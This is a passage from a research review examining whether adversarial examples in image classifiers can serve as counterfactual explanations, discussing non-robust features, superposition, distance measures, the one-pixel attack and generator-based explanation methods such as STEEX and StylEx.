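For CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, the squared distance from a random image to a 20-dimensional ellipsoid of moderate size is about 509. The squared distance between two random images is 512, so the ellipsoid is about as far away as another random image. At the full 3,072 dimensions, the first term vanishes. Salvatore and colleagues draw the radii evenly between 6 and 30, to match the estimated volume of the standard network's region, and report a squared distance of about 50. Their formula gives 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which underestimates the distance when the radii are this unequal. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself gives about 52, so the reported figure is right.

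However, a squared distance of 50 is still too large for an adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that changes no value by more than 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3, while one with a squared length of 50 changes a typical value by more than 30 brightness steps. The ellipsoid shows why a large region should be much closer than a thin one, but not why it should be close enough for the change to be invisible.

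The dimension estimates measure how widely the samples spread, which depends on where the samples began. The regions themselves have all 3,072 dimensions, for robust and standard networks alike, because a network's probabilities change continuously and an image above 90 per cent stays above it after a small enough step in any direction. A million images of pure noise, with no search, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The standard network's 3,060 therefore mostly reflects how little the search had to alter the noise before the network classified it as a cat. For robust networks, the search has to move much further from the noise, and its endpoints resemble each other more. Dimension and distance therefore partly measure the same thing, which makes the second prediction less of an independent test.

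Salvatore and colleagues checked whether starting from noise distorts the distances by repeating the search for the class "truck" from photographs of other things. The distances closely followed those from noise but were slightly shorter. The researchers did not repeat the dimension estimates from photographs.

The correlation between smaller regions and higher robust accuracy across 18 networks can't show which causes the other. Adversarial training, the dominant defence, could cause both. A better test would shrink the regions by some other means and check whether robustness increased. The main directions in which samples from the robust networks' regions vary match those of real photographs only slightly better than chance, so the regions don't shrink towards real photographs in any simple way.

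### What this means for a counterfactual search

These doubts don't affect the finding that matters most for explanations, which is that a standard network's "truck" region comes very close to photographs of other things and contains almost nothing that looks like a truck. Images of real trucks make up a tiny share of the region and are much further from the starting photograph, so the search stops long before it reaches one. A tilted boundary leads to the same result, because the shortest path to it follows directions in which real images hardly vary.

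Greater robustness changes this slowly. Salvatore and colleagues show samples from four CIFAR-10 networks. At a robust accuracy of 43 per cent, every sample still looked like noise. A dog and a horse were recognisable at 60 per cent, and a horse, a dog and a deer at 71 per cent. The recognisable samples came from the classes with the lowest-dimensional regions, whose participation ratios were about 300 in the 60 per cent network and between 80 and 140 in the 71 per cent network. The other classes still produced images that no person would label as the network did.

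Small changes to an image can overturn about a fifth of the correct decisions made by even the highest-scoring classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard, and stronger attacks could only raise that share. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top classifier on CIFAR-10 gets 93.6 per cent of unaltered images right, but only 75.28 per cent under changes of up to 8/255. On ImageNet, the top classifier's accuracy falls from 78.8 per cent to 62.12 per cent under changes of up to 4/255. The newest classifier on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

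## The view that the imperceptible change is a true explanation

A standard classifier labels the speckled picture of a building "car", as anyone can check by running it, so the counterfactual is true. The speckle is also close to the smallest change that alters the label, which is what Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to give. People can't interpret the speckle, but that may be due to the limits of human eyesight rather than a fault in the search.

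The strongest support for this view comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns any pattern that predicts the label. Training doesn't favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a classifier that relies on such textures can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these patterns because human vision isn't sharp enough or because people can't grasp fine detail spread across a whole image.

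### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, the label y is either +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero. It is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image:

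E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It predicts the label in real images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

For a linear feature, the second quantity is easy to calculate. Suppose f measures an image's position along one direction, in which the images have a standard deviation of s. Scaling the variance to 1 means dividing by s, so a perturbation of l2 length ε can shift the feature by ε/s, and its usefulness under attack is ρ − ε/s. With ρ at 0.3 and ε at 0.5, the feature is robust only if s is at least about 1.7. If s is 0.05, the same perturbation looks tiny to a person but moves the image by ten standard deviations of the real images. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a problem with two Gaussian classes and trace the vulnerability to this mismatch between the l2 norm and the distance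 that the data imply.

Tanay and Griffin also blamed adversarial examples on directions in which images hardly vary, but they thought classifiers give weight to these directions because of overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues claim that the directions carry real information about the label.

### Training on labels that look wrong

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* tested this claim on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained a standard classifier and chose a target class for every training image. They then searched for a perturbation that made the classifier choose the target, limiting its l2 length to 0.5, which changes a typical pixel value by about two brightness steps. They labelled each altered image with its target class, so a cat altered imperceptibly towards "deer" was labelled a deer. Nearly all the labels in this new training set look wrong to a person. Finally, they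 trained a new classifier on the set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

When they chose the targets at random, the new classifier got 63.3 per cent of the ordinary photographs right, where guessing would get 10 per cent. When they used a fixed rule, in which every cat became a deer and every deer a dog, it got 43.7 per cent right. The second result is the more striking one, because a classifier that had learned the visible shapes would call every cat in the test a deer and score close to zero. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9 and 64.4 per cent. (Ordinary training gives 95.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 96.6 per cent on this version of ImageNet.)

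The perturbations evidently contained patterns that help networks recognise deer in unaltered images. Such patterns would also explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another, since networks that learn from similar data would learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned the most from those images.

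In their other experiment, they removed non-robust features from the training images. They began with an adversarially trained classifier and an ordinary training image x. They picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until the classifier's last internal layer had nearly the same values as it had for x. They gave the resulting image the label of x. It contained the features that the robust classifier uses to recognise x, while its other features came from an unrelated picture and did not predict the label. As a control, they built a second training set the same way with a standard classifier.

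| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under perturbations of l2 length 0.25 | Under perturbations of l2 length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images built from the robust classifier | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

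Ordinary training on the changed images thus produced a partly robust classifier, so the training method alone can't be the cause of vulnerability. But the new classifier had less than a third of the adversarially trained one's robustness at a length of 0.5. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and measured robustness of about 19 per cent at that length. They measured about 12 per cent when the attack could change every value by 4/255, but that is a larger attack, since it allows l2 lengths of up to 0.87. They conclude that the data are not the only source of vulnerability either.

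### Objections from other researchers

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, and that each independently reproduced the relabelling experiment.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of visible features. A classifier that used only ten provably robust features, trained on the randomly relabelled images, reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs. Goh compares this with a total of 88 per cent, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3 per cent for CIFAR-10, so the leak may matter more than Goh's comparison implies. When the images were relabelled by the fixed rule, a classifier using these features reached only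 6.81 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so the leak weakens only the result from random relabelling.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) raises another concern about the definition. A feature can count as useful and non-robust because it mixes a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one, and an attacker would then exploit only the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but argue that their experiment rules it out. Under the fixed rule, the useful part of such a feature would be paired with the wrong label, so the new classifier would fail on ordinary photographs.

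The most serious objection is that some adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built such examples to fool one network without fooling ten others. Each step of the search lowered the attacked network's loss for the target class and the other networks' loss for the correct class. With changes of up to 8/255, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6 per cent of the time but transferred to a newly trained one only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for standard perturbations.

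Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them. The new classifier got 2.5 per cent of ordinary photographs right, compared with 23.7 per cent with standard perturbations of the same size. It had learned the visible shapes instead and gave 75.9 per cent of the photographs the next label in the list, labelling cats as deer, for example.

Nakkiran also built a problem whose data have no fragile patterns to learn. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran then trained a deep network until it fitted 10,000 such images almost perfectly, including the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to alter its classification of nearly every test image. When Nakkiran stopped the training early, the network was robust. Overfitting can therefore produce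 adversarial examples on its own, as Tanay and Griffin had found with similar images.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that they never denied that some adversarial perturbations are bugs that contain no useful features. They claim that standard attacks do exploit useful features, so removing the bugs will not remove the vulnerability. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, as their account predicts for perturbations without useful features. I find no conflict between the two sets of results. But the existence of such bugs is a problem for counterfactual explanations, because a search that only looks for a nearby change of label does not favor useful features over bugs.

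Eric Wallace showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even without invisible perturbations. For instance, it can learn to read digits from pictures of clothing labelled with a digit classifier's predictions. A new network trained on Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images might therefore be picking up mainly what the old network had learned. Ilyas and colleagues reply that this restates their own hypothesis, since the old network can only pass on useful features if it has them.

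Li and colleagues accept that non-robust features help a classifier but doubt that they capture anything real about the objects. They trained networks on the non-robust images by three methods that use no labels, then measured how well a simple classifier could sort photographs using the features each network had learned. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, accuracy with the non-robust images was 31 per cent of that with the original images, against 79 per cent for the robust ones. They call non-robust features shortcuts that work for one kind of training. That counts against treating the speckle as a fact about cars. But a counterfactual is supposed to explain one particular classifier, so a shortcut that the classifier uses is still part of the explanation.

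*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a middle position. It proposes that non-robust features respond to small patterns that usually occur with larger ones people can recognise, in which case the speckle would be a fragment of something visible.

### Three features in two dimensions

A newer explanation looks at how networks store features. Suppose a layer has to represent wheels, fur and leaves but has only two neurons, so that its state is a point in a plane. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

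wheels = (1, 0), fur = (−0.5, 0.87), leaves = (−0.5, −0.87)

An image with amounts a, b and c of the three features puts the layer at the sum of the three arrows, each multiplied by its amount. To read off the wheels, the next layer measures how far this point lies along the wheels arrow, which gives

a − b/2 − c/2

Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and the unwanted terms in b and c are called interference. If an image shows only wheels, the reading is exact. Most features are absent from most images, so the overlap usually does little harm.

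An attacker can exploit the overlap. Suppose an image has wheels at 1 and the other two features at 0, and the network outputs "car" as long as the reading stays above 0.5. Raising fur and leaves by 0.5 each lowers the reading to 0.5, although the wheels haven't changed. The sideways parts of the two pushes cancel. The smallest attack lowers wheels by a third and raises the other two by a sixth each. Its l2 length is 0.41, compared with 0.5 if each feature had its own neuron. The image still has 0.67 of its wheels, enough for a network with one neuron per feature to still output "car".

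When n features are spread evenly over m dimensions, the smallest successful attack on a linear reading shrinks by a factor of √(n/m). That factor is 1.22 for three features in two dimensions and 2.24 for 100 features in 20. These reductions are modest, since making a perturbation 30 times shorter would take 900 features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the attacker can exploit interference again at every layer, so the errors accumulate.

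### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present, because networks pack in more features per dimension, which is called superposition, when the features are rarer. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable to perturbations a tenth as long as the input. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, so in these small networks superposition and robustness each affected the other.

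Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction in real networks, using ResNet18 ImageNet classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training. Since nobody knows such a network's features in advance, they used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders rebuilt activity more accurately in the robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active dictionary entries from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many unrelated features, but a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

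Evidence from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, points partly the other way. They estimated the number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity is spread over its entries. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the number by up to half in the early layers but raised it by up to four times in the deep ones. Across their experiments, adversarial training tended to add features when the task was easy for the network and remove them when it was hard. ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10, so these results may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's findings. But they rule out the idea that networks become robust only by reducing superposition.

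Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which every input number is evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so they could check whether a perturbation had changed the correct label. Their linear network had to pass the evidence through fewer dimensions than there were classes, which made the directions representing the classes overlap. The attacks matched the direction they had calculated from these overlaps, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. This match does little to show that superposition caused the vulnerability, because the calculated direction is the gradient of a linear score, which a gradient attack would follow with or without superposition. In a better test, they gave the network as many dimensions as classes and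 found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

They offer another explanation of transfer. When the input features were independent, networks that started from different random weights arranged them differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98 per cent transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final scores in vision transformers, a common design for image classifiers. They used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack from "truck" to "car" would move the scores of the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. With two dimensions for ten classes, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89, but the classifier got only 58.7 per cent of unaltered images right. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent and the correlation fell to 0.16.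 Some attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between the classes in the final layer can't be the main reason for those attacks. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

These accounts differ from Ilyas and colleagues' account of what makes a feature fragile. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the label. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new classifier could learn from the relabelled images because the perturbations activated overlapping combinations of useful features, but they did not test this.

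Elimadi (2026) tries to join the two theories in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* Elimadi trained the same kind of small network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but made 30 features strong by multiplying them by 6 and 70 faint by multiplying them by 0.2. The faint features stood in for non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity, while ordinary training dropped none at two of the levels. If real networks behave the same way, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves fewer features to store.

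The result depends heavily on the set-up. The attacks in this experiment have a length of about 1, five times the largest value of a faint feature, so it would be surprising if the network had kept the faint features. The task also has no labels, and "non-robust" here means only "faint". Ilyas and colleagues also require a non-robust feature to predict the class.

### A signal the classifier uses or an accident of storage

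Suppose the speckle on the building contains a faint texture that also appears in real photographs of cars, and the classifier has learned to treat that texture as evidence for "car". The counterfactual then explains the decision. The classifier labelled the image "building" partly because the texture was missing, and the same texture affects how it labels real cars. An engineer who knew this could investigate whether the texture comes from the cars or from something else, such as the cameras used to photograph them.

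Now suppose that the speckle slightly activates several hundred features for fur, leaves and other things, whose directions happen to overlap with the one for "car". The label still changes, so the counterfactual is still true. But if real photographs never activate those features in that combination, the combination has played no part in how the classifier tells cars from buildings, and its absence is a poor explanation of why the classifier didn't label the original image "car".

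The usual tests don't separate the two cases. When an adversarial example transfers between networks, both may use the same texture, or both may have stored their features in a similar arrangement. Learning from relabelled images is better evidence of a useful signal, but if Gorton and Lewis are right, accidental overlaps could produce the same result. A more direct test would be to remove the suspected pattern from real photographs of cars and check whether the classifier gets more of them wrong.

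The closest thing to this in the work of Ilyas and colleagues is the accuracy that a classifier loses when it can't use non-robust features. Adversarial training reduced accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points across thousands of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. This suggests that ordinary classifiers get some of their accuracy from such features, although adversarial training may also reduce accuracy for other reasons. Nakkiran expects an ordinary gradient search to pick up both useful features and meaningless noise, so the speckle on a particular building probably contains both. None of these experiments separates the two for a particular image, which would be necessary to know how much of the speckle explains the decision.

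## The view that the distance measure or the meaning of pixels is at fault

Even if the speckle carries a signal that the classifier uses, an engineer who can't see it learns nothing from it. Wachter and colleagues foresaw this problem and argued that it arises because attack researchers measure distance badly and because the altered image does not come from a "possible world".

The phrase goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. On his account, "if the applicant had earned more, the bank would have approved the loan" is true if the bank approves the loan in the closest possible world where the applicant earns more. Lewis never fully specified what makes one world closer than another, and Freiesleben notes that Lewis considered this the weak spot of the theory. A computer search, however, needs a formula for distance.

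### A distance that favours few changes

As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues recommend an l1 norm with a weight for each feature k:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a feature's values and their median. If incomes typically lie £10,000 from the median, a rise of £5,000 adds 0.5 to the distance. Dividing each change by the feature's MAD puts features with different units on a common scale, and a few extreme values hardly affect the MAD.

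They chose the l1 norm because it tends to leave most features unchanged, and people find an explanation easier to follow if it mentions only one or two changes. With the squared l2 norm, the search tends to spread the change over many features, because two half-sized changes together add only half as much to the distance as one full-sized change.

Their main example is a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. A prediction of 0 is average. The data record race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and networks trained on them are biased against black students. For one black student with a predicted grade of −0.77, the searches for a prediction of 0 gave these results:

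| Distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Squared l2, race unrestricted | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| Squared l2, race fixed at 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Squared l2, scaled by standard deviation, race fixed at 0 or 1 | 3.4 | 33.4 | 0 |
| l1, weighted by MAD, race fixed at 0 or 1 | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

A race of −0.3 means nothing, and a grade average of 5.3 is beyond the usual American scale, which ends at about 4. In the last row, the network would predict an average grade if the student had an exam score of 33.5 and were white. This explanation is usable, and it also reveals the bias. So for tabular data, the choice of distance can determine whether the result makes sense, although here the researchers also had to restrict race to its two actual values.

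The weighting doesn't carry over easily to images. If a feature has the same value in more than half the data, its MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. This happens with nearly every yes-or-no feature and with most pixels in handwritten digits, which are black in most of the images. Pixels in colour photographs avoid the problem, but they vary by roughly similar amounts, so the weighting has little effect and the search returns a scatter of coloured dots, much as it does with a plain l1 norm. Wachter and colleagues tested their distance only on tables, and wrote that relying on counterfactuals to explain decisions about images would require further research.

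### One pixel and a printed photograph

Browne and Swift agree that changing a few features makes a better explanation than changing thousands. But they deny that the number of features changed distinguishes explanations from adversarial examples, citing an attack that changes a single pixel.

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes each possible attack with five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each of up to 100 rounds, it combines the current candidates to make 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaces its parent if it fools the classifier better. The search uses only the classifier's probabilities, so it needs no gradient.

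The one-pixel attack succeeded on 64 to 73 per cent of images, depending on the network, in a version of CIFAR-10 from the competition website Kaggle that includes blurred and damaged images. It succeeded on 23 to 35 per cent of images in the original CIFAR-10 and on 16 per cent of ImageNet photographs classified by AlexNet. Browne and Swift write that one pixel is enough in most cases, but this is true only of the Kaggle images, some of which the networks had misclassified before the attack.

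Their argument doesn't depend on a majority, though. Changing a single pixel is the sparsest possible change to an image, and it is usually visible because Su and colleagues put no limit on its size. On average, the attack changed each of the pixel's colour values by about half the full range. Yet learning that a different pixel would have changed the label doesn't help anyone understand why a picture of a dog is labelled "ship". Wachter and colleagues cite this attack in a footnote but don't discuss what such a change would explain.

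The example shows that sparsity is not sufficient, but it doesn't establish Browne and Swift's further claim that every distance over pixels must fail. It also concerns a somewhat different weakness from the speckle. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that a network vulnerable to ordinary attacks may resist single-pixel ones, and vice versa. Su and colleagues suggest that Goodfellow's explanation, in which many small effects add up, isn't needed to account for their results.

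Freiesleben gives a better reason to doubt that a new distance would help. The speckled picture looks almost identical to the original, so any distance that matches human judgement should also be small between them, and the search would still return the speckle. A distance that excluded it would have to be large for some invisible changes. Freiesleben considers measuring distance in one of the network's last layers, but doubts that this would work, because units there often respond to several unrelated things. Freiesleben regards whether the right distance would produce fewer adversarial examples as an empirical question. The perceptual distance that Zaher and colleagues proposed in 2026 is one attempt to answer it.

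Browne and Swift dispute the claim about possible worlds. They cite experiments in which printed adversarial images still fooled the classifier after being photographed with cheap cameras. They also argue that edited and artificial pictures are so common that it would be odd to call them impossible.

This reply works only if "possible" is read literally. Wachter and colleagues meant the "space of real-images", and a picture can exist on paper without resembling anything a camera would normally record. Browne and Swift concede that noise with exactly these properties is unlikely to occur by chance. Whether a counterfactual has to be likely or only possible may depend on its purpose. Someone who wants advice on a future loan application needs a likely one, but an engineer who wants to know how a classifier could fail may need only a possible one.

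### Features that mean something to people

Browne and Swift themselves argue that a counterfactual explains a decision only if the quantities it changes mean something to the person reading it, as income and body-mass index do. Even a feature that should have played no part can be informative. For example, if changing only an applicant's gender would change a hiring decision, the applicant has a good reason to reject the decision. Single pixels don't have this kind of meaning, because what people look for in a picture is spread over many pixels in no fixed arrangement.

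They conclude that researchers must find meaningful quantities inside the network. In their invented example, the network labelled an image "building" because hidden neuron 41435, which usually responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32. At 0.87, the label would have been "car". By "meaningful" they mean only that a neuron correlates reliably with a human concept. Even this is rare, and they cite one neuron that responds to many kinds of sports ball but another that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

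The law students' data show that meaningful features are not enough. A grade average is easy to understand, but one of the searches with the squared l2 norm produced a counterfactual that raised a student's average from 2.7 to 8.4. A hidden layer with thousands of meaningful neurons would have the same problem as an image with thousands of pixels, because a search could change the label by changing every neuron's activation slightly. The changes in an explanation therefore need to be few as well as meaningful, so Wachter and colleagues are partly right. A faint speckle might also raise the hubcap neuron's activation to 0.87 without adding a hubcap, and the explanation would then mention a hubcap that isn't in the picture.

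### Misclassification as the dividing line

Freiesleben thinks both sides have missed the obvious difference that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A perfect classifier of digits, for example, would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. The definitions build on this difference. Let f(x) be the label the classifier gives to x.

- An alternative to x is any input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).
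- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An adversarial is an alternative closer to x than some limit ε, for which f(x′) also differs from the true label of x′.

A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a form a person can understand, and an adversarial example depicts an adversarial.

The definitions also differ in how close the new input has to be to the original, though Freiesleben considers this difference less important. An attacker can accept an input somewhat further away than necessary, and may even prefer one, because adversarial examples well past the boundary transfer better to other networks. Extra distance does more harm to an explanation. Suppose the nearest approved loan application has a higher income, but the search returns a slightly more distant one that also changes the applicant's gender. The applicant would conclude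 that gender mattered, even if the classifier ignored it.

Freiesleben then has to explain why the same search usually returns misclassified inputs for images but not for tables. Real images fill very little of the space of possible images, and different classes lie far apart in it. An input that is close to a given photograph but has another label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's labels are unreliable for such inputs. Tables have fewer features with simpler relations between them, and changing only a few features tends to leave those relations intact. Researchers also often add constraints that keep the result close to the data.

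This agrees with the geometric accounts of Tanay and Griffin and others. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because random noise also makes a photograph unlike the training data and usually doesn't change its classification.

Freiesleben argues against Browne and Swift with two kinds of example. In the first, a loan applicant gets a loan by falsely claiming to own two more pets, and so attacks the classifier through a feature that everyone understands. The second is work by researchers, including Goyal and colleagues, who seem to produce meaningful counterfactuals for images without using higher-level concepts.

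The pets example shows that a change can be both an attack and a good explanation. An applicant who learned that two more pets would have secured the loan would know something important about the bank's software. A change can also be neither. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a photograph of a building "car", and an invisible speckle changes the label to "building". The new label is correct, so the speckled picture is not adversarial by Freiesleben's definition, but the speckle explains no more than any other. Misclassification therefore distinguishes attacks from other counterfactuals, but it doesn't answer Browne and Swift's question of what separates useful explanations from useless ones.

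### When nobody knows the true label

The definition of an adversarial example also requires the input to have a true label. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have none, because experts disagree about them or because they are unrealistic, so these inputs can't be adversarial. This excludes the noise images that Salvatore and colleagues' networks confidently classified as cats, and the picture whose right half had turned mid-grey in Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem.

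The second case matters more because a good classifier should produce it. If the decision boundary runs where people would put it, the nearest input across it is a digit halfway between a 3 and an 8, and people will disagree about which it is. The definition is therefore hardest to apply to the counterfactuals of the best classifiers. It is easy to apply to the speckled building because everyone still sees a building.

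In the lending case, it isn't clear what the true label would be. Browne and Swift distinguish a prediction, which someone can check against the world, from a decision that creates the fact it describes. When a bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant doesn't get one, and no independent fact shows that "refused" was the wrong label. One could define the true label as whether the applicant would have repaid, but nobody can observe that for someone who never received the money, let alone for the slightly altered applicant in the counterfactual.

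Someone who has only the output of a search therefore needs another source for the true label. A person can label an ordinary photograph by looking at it, but a medical scan requires a specialist, and a specialist who hoped to learn from the classifier may be unsure of the label. Freiesleben admits that attacks on images achieve misclassification more or less by accident, and that true labels can be expensive or unknown.

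To avoid this problem, Freiesleben suggests defining an adversarial example as a small change to features that have no causal bearing on the correct answer. Ballet and colleagues did something similar for tabular data in 2019, when they asked experts which features were irrelevant to a decision and then altered those. But a causal model of the features is hard to obtain, and Freiesleben doubts that it should be written in terms of pixels. The proposal therefore requires a description of the image in larger, meaningful units, as Browne and Swift had asked for.

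### Swapping regions between photographs

Several research groups have changed the units of the search instead of its distance. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, take pieces from a second photograph, which they call the distractor and which the classifier already assigns to the target class. They expected that adjusting pixels directly would not give interpretable results. In their main experiment, on photographs of 200 bird species, the network's last convolutional layer describes an image as a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 512 numbers in each. The method replaces cells in the original's grid with cells from the distractor's:

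new grid = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here f(I) and f(I′) are the grids of the original and the distractor, P rearranges the distractor's cells, and a is 1 for each cell to be replaced and 0 for the others. The ∘ multiplies each cell's numbers by that cell's value. The method aims to change the label with as few replacements as possible. At each step it tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible swaps and keeps the one that most increases the probability of the target class, stopping when the label changes.

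For birds this took 7.4 swaps on average when the target species was chosen at random and 5.3 when it was a similar one. One explanation was that a crested auklet would look more like a red-faced cormorant if it had the cormorant's beak. The cells lay on the bird 97 per cent of the time, but only 20 per cent of the swaps matched the same body part in both photographs, and one replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs.

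The network's grid sets the size of the pieces, and the distractor supplies their content. Because no one chose a vocabulary in advance, the reader has to work out that a highlighted square means "beak". The choice of distractor matters less than one might expect. When given different photographs of the same target species, the method picked the same cell of the original as most important 78 per cent of the time.

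Freiesleben's use of this method against Browne and Swift is unconvincing because the method swaps the network's high-level features, not pixels. The pictures with a pasted beak only illustrate the swap. Goyal and colleagues measure the change of label on the altered grid of features, and there may be no image that would produce that grid. Each cell in such a deep layer also takes in most of the photograph, although it responds mainly to the middle of its area, so the highlighted square shows only roughly what was swapped.

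They also tested whether the explanations help people learn. Twenty-six graduate students practised telling pairs of bird species apart and then took a test without help. They scored 78.8 per cent when their mistakes in practice had been followed by counterfactual explanations, 74.3 per cent with heat maps of the important regions, and 71.1 per cent with no explanation. The confidence level for the advantage of counterfactuals was only 87 per cent over no explanation and 51 per cent over heat maps, so the study is weak evidence that they help. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende and colleagues, 2022) later sought semantically consistent swaps, and added a vocabulary of named parts and attributes to show which contributed most to the decision.

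### Editing layouts, styles and named concepts

A generator allows larger edits that still produce a coherent picture. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) first uses a segmentation network to divide a picture into regions such as road, car and sky. A second network encodes the appearance of the regions, and a generator rebuilds the picture from the regions and this code. The search then changes only the code, so the layout stays fixed. For a classifier that decides whether a car should stop or move forward, the search can change a traffic light's appearance but can't move a pedestrian off the road. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, a survey first posted in 2021 and updated since, describes a successor called OCTET that can also move objects.

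In STEEX, the people who labelled the segmentation network's training images chose the vocabulary of the explanations. Jacob and colleagues also let users narrow it by naming the regions that an explanation must be about. The restriction makes the result readable, but STEEX has no direct way to show that the classifier responds to where objects are, or to something that has no region of its own.

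*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduces StylEx, a method that learns its vocabulary during training. StylEx uses a generator with many style coordinates, internal numbers that each tend to control one visible property. An ordinary generator might never learn the details that matter to a particular classifier, such as small signs of disease in a photograph of a retina. Lang and colleagues therefore train the generator together with an encoder that turns real images into codes, and add a penalty whenever the classifier's output for the rebuilt image differs from its output for the original.

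An algorithm then moves each coordinate up and down in many images and records the average effect on the score of the target class. It keeps the coordinate with the largest effect, sets aside the images whose scores changed enough when that coordinate moved, and repeats the process on the rest. To explain one decision, it can adjust one coordinate after another until the label changes. People name the coordinates only afterwards, by looking at what each one changes in the images. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the names included pupil shape, open mouth and pointed ears.

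This comes closer than STEEX to what Browne and Swift wanted, because the classifier influences which properties enter the vocabulary. But the penalty that makes the generator preserve the classifier's output could also lead it to reproduce a faint pattern that the classifier responds to. A coordinate might then change both the ears and the pattern, and a person would name it after the ears. Lang and colleagues report that people in their user studies understood the attributes. This shows that the visible changes are coherent, but not that they alone change the score.

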